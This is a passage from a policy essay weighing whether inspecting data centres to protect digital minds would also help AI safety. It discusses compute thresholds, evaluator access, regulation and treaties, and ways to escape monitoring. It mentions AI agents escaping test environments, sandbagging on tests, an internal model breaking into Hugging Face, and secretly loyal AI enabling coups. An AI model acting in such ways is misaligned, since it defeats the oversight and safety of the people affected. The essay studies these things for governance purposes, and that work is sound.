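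This is also the more important kind of monitoring for digital people, because they would run rather than train, so a limit on training would never apply to them. The limit on cluster size might, but 16 H100s could have enough processing power for about 32 minds. If so, someone could imprison that many people without declaring the computer. If each emulation needs at least 10,000 chips, however, every digital person would live at a declared site.

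### Two searches compared

Inspectors looking for mistreated minds and those looking for dangerous AI would need much of the same information, but they would have to use it differently.

| | Mistreated minds | Dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Essential, perhaps down to single machines | Essential, mainly for large clusters |
| What is running? | Mostly minds already in operation | Training runs, and models already in operation |
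| How many chips are involved? | Possibly one | Thousands or more to train a leading model; far fewer to run a copy |
| Does sampling work? | Only if the abuse is widespread | Yes, for large training runs |
| Who might report it? | Perhaps nobody, if the owner acts alone | Hundreds of employees |
| What must a test detect? | Consciousness, and suffering or lack of consent | Dangerous abilities or intentions |
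| How good are the tests? | No accepted test | Useful but unreliable |

The biggest practical difference is how many chips inspectors have to check. Training a leading model takes so many chips that a few hundred random inspections will probably find one that took part. But if a lone abuser keeps one victim on one chip out of 100,000, inspectors have to check 90,000 chips for a 90% chance of finding it. A system that could reliably find individual victims would therefore easily find large AI training runs, but one designed to find training runs would miss nearly all the victims.

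This supports the claim that protecting digital people would make AI safer, provided that somebody builds the more demanding system. That system would have to identify what was running on each machine, so it could also expose rogue deployments inside AI companies. But it would be more expensive and intrusive than anything Scher and colleagues propose for AI, which makes it less likely to be built. A cheaper system might cover only registered homes for digital people, and its inspectors might never visit an AI company.

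Inspectors would then have to judge what they found, and no accepted test shows whether software is conscious. Asking the software would help little, since its developer may have trained it to give a particular answer. Emulations should be easier to judge. If an emulation works as its original brain did, inspectors could look for the patterns of activity that accompany pain in living people, though an owner who had modified the emulation might have changed those patterns. Even if inspectors found a person in pain, they would have to decide whether that person was a prisoner or had volunteered for an unpleasant simulation.

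Some tests of dangerous abilities exist, such as the replication tests in *RepliBench*. Passing one is good evidence that a model has the ability, but a model might fail only because the tester gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools, or because it recognised the test and held back. Baker and colleagues describe existing tests of both risks and safeguards as limited, and warn that a rule based on a test score or an amount of computing may not match the harm it is meant to prevent.

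Testers can improve capability tests because later events sometimes reveal what they missed, such as when a model they cleared breaks into a company. But if inspectors wrongly decide that a suffering mind feels nothing, later events may never reveal the mistake.

An unreliable test also does more harm when inspectors have to use it often. Suppose one in every 1,000 computing jobs involves an abused mind, and a test detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the innocent jobs. Among 100,000 jobs, it would find 90 of the 100 real cases and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. If there were only 200 large AI training runs a year, a capability test with the same false alarm rate would raise at most ten false alarms, and experts could investigate every one.

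### An inspector with the wrong orders

Suppose a country passes a law to protect digital minds. The law lets inspectors enter any large data centre, identify the main computing jobs and test for abuse. To reassure companies, it forbids the inspectors to disclose anything else they learn.

Suppose an inspector visits a site with 100,000 H100s, where a company is training a model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. She checks the chips and reads their logs. One job has used all the chips for 30 days, and the training data is mostly computer code. There are no emulations on the site. The best available welfare test finds no cause for concern, so she records that the site has passed.

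She had seen evidence that would have worried someone else. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, the job had already used about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI researchers' draft. But nobody had asked her to test the model's hacking ability, and she may not have known how. Even if she had become suspicious, the law would have required her to keep quiet. Scher and colleagues include a similar restriction in their draft, which allows inspectors on a challenge visit to pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. American meat inspectors who saw cruelty before 1978 were in a similar position.

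Better technology could make an accidental discovery even less likely. Baker and colleagues describe confidential methods in which a sealed program could examine the model and report only a pass or a fail. This would protect the company's secrets and could also protect a digital person's thoughts, but no inspector would see the training data or have a chance to become suspicious.

If the model's welfare had been in doubt, she would have had to examine its reasoning, and might have noticed a plan to deceive its developers. So her work is most likely to expose a dangerous AI when that AI might also be a victim. She would give the least attention to a highly capable hacking system that showed no sign of feeling anything.

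Legislators could fix much of this without much extra expense. They could require inspectors to send their records of how many chips were used, and for how long, to an AI safety agency, which could then enforce a compute threshold without testing the model. They could also add a test for dangerous abilities to the sealed program, since different tests can use much the same equipment. But concern for digital people wouldn't lead to either change by itself. Somebody already worried about dangerous AI would have to ask for them, preferably while legislators were still deciding what inspectors could look at.

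## Would it bind the companies and governments that control the computers?

Even if legislators told data centre inspectors to look for dangerous AI as well as suffering minds, an inspector could achieve very little if the company had chosen her, if nobody had to act on her report, or if the project belonged to the government that employed her. The most capable AI projects run on the largest computers, and the companies and governments behind them usually own those computers, guard them or write the rules for them. Their control over inspections is probably the most damaging objection to the idea that protecting digital people would make AI safer.

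Better security can help a dangerous owner, because the measures that keep out thieves and rivals also make it harder for a worried employee to copy evidence for a journalist. Monitoring can restrain the owner only if the monitor is independent, can order a halt and can expect the owner to obey. Few monitors meet all three conditions. A newspaper is independent of the companies it reports on but can't shut them down. A company's own safety team can sometimes stop a project, but it works for the people who want the project finished.

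None of the main arrangements described below, all in place by December 2026, clearly gives anyone the power to stop a training run.

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, with stricter duties above about 10^25 FLOP | Restricting or withdrawing a model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
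| California's frontier AI law | Developers that train models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers, from January 2027 | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Publishing what they find, with redactions |
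| White House accord | Companies that chose to sign | None in law |

### What regulators can order

The European Commission has the strongest powers in the table and doesn't depend on the companies it regulates. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission normally starts by demanding documents. If these don't settle the matter, its AI Office can evaluate the model.

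By December the Commission had mostly asked questions. Mondaq dates the Commission's first formal requests for information to 29 August, though Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Three months after its powers took effect, the Commission was still trying to find out how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe.

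It also relies heavily on what developers choose to declare. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers. The signatories urge the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about matters such as compute use, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

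Even full enforcement would mainly control what a company sells. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A developer could follow her advice and still run the system in its own data centres. Following it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, where an internal research model did most of the damage.

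The threat of losing European customers works only on a company that needs them. A developer with €50 billion in annual turnover would risk a fine of at most €1.5 billion, less than a twentieth of what New Carlisle cost. If it expected its next model to give it a decisive lead, it might accept both the fine and the loss of the European market.

Several American states, including California, New York and Illinois, have passed frontier AI laws. California's has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. But the law gives the state no inspectors and no authority to halt a project.

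New York shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators later dropped that provision.

Courts may be more forceful than either statute. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If all 80 violated California's frontier AI law and drew the maximum penalty, OpenAI would owe $80 million, which it could easily afford. A judge's order to stop an unlawful practice would be harder to ignore, because companies very rarely defy courts openly. However, a lawsuit usually begins after something has gone wrong and can take years.

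Federal law could change too. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. But they may not be able to pass new laws while Donald Trump is president.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most AI risk management was still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues reviewed it in February 2026, and the newest commitments are voluntary too. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access an employee has. Later that month Trump and the leading AI companies agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into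 the spotlight*), but no official can make a company do so.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving this kind of access to METR, the nonprofit that had studied rogue deployments earlier in the year. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they hide.

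A separate METR study of Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn with good access. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. They also concluded that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. While the study was under way, Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

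METR was free to state these unflattering conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, but the redactions leave readers unable to check METR's reasoning. Nobody was required to act on the result, either. An embarrassing report may influence investors, customers and legislators, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. This pressure is real, but a company determined to carry on could ignore it.

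OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's alignment tests.

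In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a safety researcher complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

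In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may at least disclose the refusal.

Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believe this was because of how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to evaluators.

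The companies choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. METR accepts donations but no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These ties seem to conflict with Anthropic's own statement that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate.

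Evaluators working on these terms could offer digital people little protection, because a company that mistreated them could keep the evaluators away from the relevant servers, redact the evidence or decline to renew the contract. Evaluators looking for dangerous AI face the same problem. The access they have came from companies' fear of AI and of public anger about it, and concern for digital minds played no part.

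### When the owner is a government

A government is harder to bind than a company because it commands the people who would enforce a halt order. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and an American state can't regulate a federal weapons laboratory. Suppose a defence ministry trained an AI by having it fight copies of a soldier's mind in thousands of simulated battles. It could keep the AI and the copies on a classified computer and prosecute any employee who told an outside inspector about either.

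Concentrating AI in government hands might still reduce some dangers in some circumstances. Barnett and Scher compare several possible futures, using their own judgement to rate the risks. In one, the United States races to develop advanced AI in a national project and tries to control AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse there as low, since few outsiders would have access to dangerous systems, but they rate the risks of losing control of the AI, of war, and of locking in a bad regime as high.

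Rivalry gives governments a reason to refuse restraint. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. A government that expects its rival to keep going may see a halt order as surrender, even if the order comes from its own regulator.

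Rival governments might restrain each other without inspectors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states will sabotage any AI project that threatens their survival, by hacking it or, if necessary, bombing the data centre, and that fear of sabotage should discourage anyone from seeking dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A foreign intelligence service would be independent of the project and could stop the work without needing anyone to obey an order.

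However, this depends on rivals being able to see the project and damage it. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign states. Computers secured well enough to protect digital people would keep out both. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend putting AI data centres far from population centres, so that an attack would kill fewer people. If digital people lived in the data centres, an attack could still kill many of them.

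### What nuclear inspections show

The IAEA's inspectors don't work for the owners of the nuclear plants they visit, but the inspection rules are weakest for the states with the most dangerous programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five choose which of their civilian facilities to open to inspection and exclude their weapons programmes, while other members must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. Under a similar treaty on AI, inspectors might check every country except the ones that were ahead in developing it.

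The IAEA also can't close a plant. If it finds that a state is breaking the rules, it can report the matter to the United Nations Security Council, where each of the same five states has a veto.

North Korea shows what may happen when a state refuses to comply. By early 1993 inspectors had found that its account of its plutonium didn't match the evidence, and they asked to visit two more sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision after talks with the United States, but expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty the following year and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors were independent and correct, and their findings gave other governments years of useful warning, but nobody was willing to accept the consequences of forcing North Korea to stop.

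Inspection has worked much better when the inspected state wanted to be believed. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It disclosed the programme two years later and let the IAEA examine the records and sites. An AI power that had decided to stop might also want inspectors, to prove to its rivals that it had stopped, but inspectors couldn't make it decide to stop.

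### When the monitor becomes the danger

A system strong enough to control every large computer would also be a great prize for anyone who wanted to control a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the wider danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which advanced AI could help a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy:

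- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The head of an AI project could build in secret loyalties. Military robots, for instance, might pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
- A few people could keep for themselves AI with superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design.

A badly designed system for policing computers could make all three easier. A leader could replace inspectors, like other officials who might refuse orders, with obedient AI. If the AI that inspected data centres were secretly loyal to someone, it could overlook that person's projects and report everyone else's. The power to halt dangerous training could also create exclusive access. If ten developers had equal numbers of chips and a ruler halted nine of them on safety grounds, the tenth would have no competitors.

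The danger would be even greater if many citizens lived on the computers. Officials with full control of the servers could do things police officers can't, such as pausing the opposition until after an election or restoring the population to last week's state, as Karnofsky's ruler did. Anyone worried about digital people should therefore want strict limits on the officials who protect them. Those limits would also make the system less useful to a dictator.

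Davidson and colleagues recommend more oversight of AI projects, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful systems among several groups so that none has them alone. They also want governments to buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft treaty would create some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the present course carries more risk. That comparison depends on how dangerous they think unrestrained AI is, and someone who expects it to be fairly safe could reasonably fear the inspectors more.

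### Dividing the power to inspect

One remedy is to have several monitors and make them agree before they stop anything. Suppose there are three, and each has a 10% chance of falling under the control of somebody who wants to protect his own dangerous project and shut down an innocent rival's. If their chances are independent, the voting rule makes a large difference:

| Monitors needed for a halt | Chance he can protect his own project | Chance he can halt a rival's |
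|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring two votes gives reasonable protection against both abuses. But the calculation fails if one person, such as a president who appoints them, can take control of all three. Today's evaluators already overlap, since METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so a new system would probably start with less independence than its designers wanted.

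Publishing the inspection software would help the monitors trust their own equipment. Each side could read the code, look for hidden functions and use attestation to check that the devices were running the published version. A ruler would find it harder to secretly add a list of projects for the software to ignore. But publication would also show anyone trying to cheat exactly what the software looked for, and nobody could be sure that the chips running it had not been compromised.

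Treaties can go further by letting each side send its own inspectors. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Neither government had to trust the other's regulators, and each could withdraw if it caught the other cheating. The treaty bound two superpowers, which the IAEA has never really done.

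Missiles are large and have to leave by the gate, but a forbidden computation can take place without anything leaving the building. A similar arrangement for data centres would need much better technology than the guards at Votkinsk had. The treaty also depended on both governments wanting it, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. An agreement on data centres would likewise last only as long as both sides preferred it to a race.

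Mutual inspection also protects each country's people mainly from the other country. American and Chinese inspectors might make sure that neither country was training a superintelligence, but ignore how each treated its own digital citizens or its own dissidents. To prevent that, the inspectors would need orders to report abuses by their own government as well as by the one they were visiting.

### What a duty to protect persons could add

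The law protects people in danger in ways that commercial regulation rarely does. In many countries, police may enter a building without a warrant if they have good reason to think someone inside is in serious danger, and the occupier can't keep them out by claiming that the building contains trade secrets. If courts recognised digital people as persons, similar powers could extend to data centres, and a judge could order a company to stop harming digital people. These powers could go further than those of a regulator who today has to ask for documents about a model.

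These protections can bind governments as well. The United States began holding foreign prisoners at its military base in Guantánamo Bay in January 2002. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that they had no right to challenge their detention in federal court. A digital prisoner's relatives might likewise take a defence ministry to court on his behalf. But the ruling came more than six years after the first prisoners arrived, and a digital person running at a thousand times normal speed could experience thousands of years in that time.

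European governments have even accepted foreign inspectors on these grounds. The Council of Europe's committee against torture can visit places where public authorities hold people against their will, including military sites, without telling the government in advance which ones. Governments can object to a visit for reasons such as national defence, but only in exceptional circumstances. The committee can't order anyone's release, but it can say publicly that a government has refused to cooperate or to improve conditions. METR has roughly the same power at Anthropic.

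The United Nations convention against torture allows no exceptions, even in wartime, whereas the EU AI Act exempts military uses. A law to protect digital people could follow the convention and refuse to exempt armies and intelligence agencies. If inspectors then gained access to classified data centres, legislators worried about AI would have a precedent for sending their own experts. That would improve AI safety where existing AI laws reach least, and it might well persuade some legislators who had rejected inspections on commercial grounds to accept them.

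Governments still torture people despite legal bans, but the bans have given victims and their lawyers something to enforce. A greater difficulty for AI safety is that the authority to intervene depends on a person being in danger. A judge could order a cluster to stop because a digital person was suffering on it, which would also stop any dangerous AI training there. But the developer could avoid this by keeping digital people off its machines. It would then face only the AI laws, unless someone persuaded the judge that the AI itself was a person.

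## Could a dangerous project run on hardware outside the system?

Inspectors whose job is to protect digital people have no reason to inspect a computer too small to run one. An AI project that can run on such a computer would therefore escape inspection, however honest and powerful the inspectors are. Published estimates of the smallest computer that could run a digital person differ by a factor of ten billion.

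### The smallest machine that could hold a person

The computing power an emulation needs depends on how much of the brain's detail it has to reproduce. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute, gives estimates for several levels of detail. If modelling groups of neurons were enough, running a human brain in real time would take about 10^15 FLOP per second, which allows one operation for each of ten trillion connections, a hundred times a second. Modelling the firing of each neuron takes about 10^18, modelling the electrical activity in each small segment of a neuron takes 10^22, and adding the cell's metabolism takes 10^25. According to AI Impacts (2015), which collects such estimates, experts at the workshop behind the roadmap found the last three levels the most plausible.

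Carlsmith (2020) gives a later and lower estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. But he was estimating how much computing a suitable program would need to do what brains do, and an emulation must also do it the way one particular brain did. His estimate is therefore better evidence about human-level AI than about digital people.

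Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, explains that an emulation has to keep every relevant detail of a brain that evolved under biological constraints, whereas the designers of an AI can use any method that works. So an AI as capable as a person might run on a machine much too small for a digital person, and a monitoring system designed around digital people would miss it.

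The number of chips in the smallest machine is simple to calculate:

chips for one mind = FLOP per second the mind needs / FLOP per second of one chip

An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This is consistent with Zanichelli and colleagues' figure of over 10^20 for a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so one H100 could have the raw speed for two minds on the lowest estimate.

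| Level of detail | FLOP per second | Chips needed | What would fit below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons (also Carlsmith's estimate) | 10^15 | 1 | Only AI on weaker hardware |
| Firing of each neuron | 10^18 | 1,000 | Clusters costing up to about $30 million |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^22 | 10 million | Every AI data centre now operating |
| Metabolism | 10^25 | 10 billion | Everything |

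If either of the two highest estimates is right, no existing computer could run a digital person in real time, so concern for digital people would give no reason to inspect those computers. The argument that protecting digital people makes AI safer therefore holds only if minds can run on fairly little computing power.

Memory requirements could greatly raise the minimum number of chips a project needs. The roadmap estimates that a model of every neuron's firing would need 8,000 terabytes of storage. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding that model would take 100,000 of them, although 1,000 would be fast enough to run it. Even the model of groups of neurons needs 50 terabytes, or 625 chips. An operator could use slower, cheaper memory, but the mind would then run more slowly.

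Someone who kidnapped a digital person might not care how slowly the victim ran. At a hundredth of normal speed, a mind that needs 10^18 FLOP per second in real time needs the processing power of only ten chips, though a year of its experience would take a century. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain on 27 ordinary processors, and one second of activity took 50 days. He saved computer memory by regenerating the connections whenever the program needed them instead of storing them. That wouldn't work for a particular person, because their memories depend on their specific connections.

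Better software could also reduce the minimum hardware a project needs. Most brain models update every connection at every time step. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating connections only when a signal arrives would reduce the computing needed by a few orders of magnitude, though the advantage shrinks in dense, highly active networks.

Given this uncertainty, cautious legislators could assume the lowest estimate and cover every chip. That would be good for AI safety but expensive. For four million chips, a floor of one chip would mean tracking each one, while a floor of 1,000 chips would mean watching at most 4,000 clusters. The floor would also fall if legislators protected AI systems as well as emulations, because many AI systems already run on a few chips.

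### A training run below the floor

Suppose that the floor is 1,000 chips. The time a developer needs to train a model is:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second of each × share of full speed achieved)

Large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of the chips' full speed. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips and about eight years on 1,000. A developer in a competitive industry can't wait eight years, so the inspectors would see almost anyone attempting a run of this size.

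Smaller runs can still produce impressive models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 5 × 10^24. They describe both as close to the leading models of the time. On 1,000 chips, DeepSeek-R1 would take about 116 days to train and gpt-oss-120B about 145. A project just below the floor could therefore have trained a model close to the leading ones of 2025 without any new discovery.

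New discoveries would let a dangerous project finish sooner on hardware outside the system. If training keeps getting three times more efficient each year, a run that would now take eight years on 1,000 chips would take about 36 days on the same chips four years from now.

Some of what the example leaves out favours the inspectors. A developer rarely gets a model right the first time, so it needs chips for experiments and failed attempts as well as the final run. It also needs to know the improved methods, and leading companies keep many of theirs secret. A small or inexperienced team might not achieve 40% of full speed.

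Other omissions favour the hidden project. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut the time from 36 days to about 18. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.3 each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, this would cut the hardware cost of a given result by a factor of about 230 in four years. Legislators could define the floor in FLOP per second rather than in chips, so that faster chips would not escape it, but the hidden computer would still get cheaper.

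Also, no one knows whether 10^26 FLOP is the point at which models become dangerous. If the first dangerous model needs a hundred times as much, a project on 1,000 chips would take a hundred times as long to train it.

### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold annual gain is a reasonable middle estimate, but the evidence behind it is weak. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares four ways of measuring progress. Applying each rate to the run of 10^26 FLOP gives very different results:

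| What researchers measured | Gain per year | Time on 1,000 chips after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 27 days |
| Computing used to train 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 55 days |
| Computing used to train image classifiers | 2.5 times | 72 days |
| Gains in language models that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09 times | About 5½ years |

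The uncertainty is large even within a single row. The 90% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from a factor of 1.54 to 6.75 a year. The run would take about 17 months at the low end and less than two days at the high end. That estimate also concerns the cost of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training them.

The low figure in the last row comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. The paper accounted for a gain of almost 7,000 times over 11 years, but most of it came from changes that save little on a small run and a great deal on a large one. Without these changes, the gain was about 2.6 times. The companies with the largest computers therefore benefited most from better algorithms, and a trend measured among them overstates what a small project would gain.

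The last row probably underestimates the hidden project, though. A run of 10^24 FLOP is small beside today's largest but several times the size of the one that produced GPT-3 in 2020, so it would get some of the benefit of scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that match or beat earlier ones trained with similar compute, and estimates a yearly improvement of 0.1 to 1.6 units on a scale of general capability, with a median of about 0.4. There were too few models to tell how far the rate depends on scale, but more data might show how much the hidden project would benefit.

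AI could also speed up its own improvement. Tadepalli models research in which AI gradually takes over more tasks while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. He finds that progress would keep accelerating only if two conditions are met. AI has to take on new research tasks fast enough, or the remaining human work limits the pace. The compute needed to run AI also has to fall fast enough, or the same chips can't supply enough automated researchers.

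Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability, because he chose the inputs to cover a range of weak evidence and left out the chips needed for experiments. Still, a large company that set off such an acceleration could find methods that, if leaked, would make the floor useless within months. The hidden project would be less likely to set it off because it has few chips for running automated researchers.

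### What else gets past the floor

A project doesn't have to train a model if somebody has published one. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which did about as well in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Test scores can overstate the ability of open models, because their developers may have tuned them to popular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be longer. But even a one-year lag is short compared with the eight years a hidden project would need to train such a model itself.

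Open models also need very little hardware. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The system would cover a computer that small only if its size threshold were set as low as possible, and inspectors who found one could not recall the copies of the model on other people's machines.

Developers can increasingly divide a training run among several sites, which weakens any rule based on the size of a single building. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia to train models together. Those sites are enormous and easy to find. Scattered small clusters with ordinary internet connections would be harder to find, and Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used such clusters on three continents to train a model in 2024. The model had ten billion parameters and took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth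 of 10^26. The method works, but nobody has publicly shown that it can produce a leading model. Counting all the chips that belong to one owner or serve one project would partly solve this problem, provided the inspectors knew who the owner was.

Smuggling shows how hard it can be to keep track of AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, despite American export controls. Its median estimate was 140,000, enough for 140 clusters of 1,000 chips each. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. The Chinese government may know where many of the smuggled chips are, so an agreement that included China could allow monitors to locate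 them. A system run only by the United States and its allies would not cover them.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computing while it runs. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on a well-known set of visual puzzles, and 88% when it used 172 times as much computing. A limit on training alone is therefore less useful than it was, because a model trained with less computing can partly catch up by using more when it runs. But this takes up chips, so a project with only 1,000 of them has to choose between running more copies of its model and giving each copy more computing.

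That constraint is also weakening. If the computation needed to run a model of a given capability keeps falling by a factor of 3.2 each year, then in four years 1,000 chips could do the work that takes more than 100,000 today.

### How much time coverage could buy

Defenders of the system can accept all of this and still argue that the first dangerous AI will probably need the largest computers, even if later copies don't. Leading developers have the most chips and get the most from each new method, so they should build dangerous AI before small projects do. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits this argument, since the agents came from one of the richest AI companies. Barnett and Scher say leading projects are easy to see because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, though they warn that this could change.

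If the reply is right, covering large computers delays the spread of a dangerous ability to machines below the floor. The delay depends on the gap in size and on how fast algorithms improve:

years of delay = ln(chips used by the first dangerous project / chips at the floor) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

Suppose the first dangerous model takes 100,000 chips, the floor is 1,000 and efficiency triples each year. A project just below the floor could match the model about 4.2 years later with a training run of the same length, or just under three years later with a run four times as long. With a floor of one chip and a run of the original length, the delay would be more than ten years. With a floor of ten million chips, there would be no delay, because the first project would already be below it.

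Other routes are much faster. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the delay lasts only until publication, which recent open models suggest is a matter of months. Countries outside the system may also have large computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that catching up to today's best models would take from about six months to a couple of years, but they add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

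The evidence suggests that the system would delay a dangerous project by months if important countries or open models are outside it, and perhaps by three to five years if only small clusters are. Four years is long enough to fix a lot of vulnerable software or negotiate a treaty, and even six months would help a government that had prepared. A sudden acceleration in AI research could make the longer delay considerably shorter.

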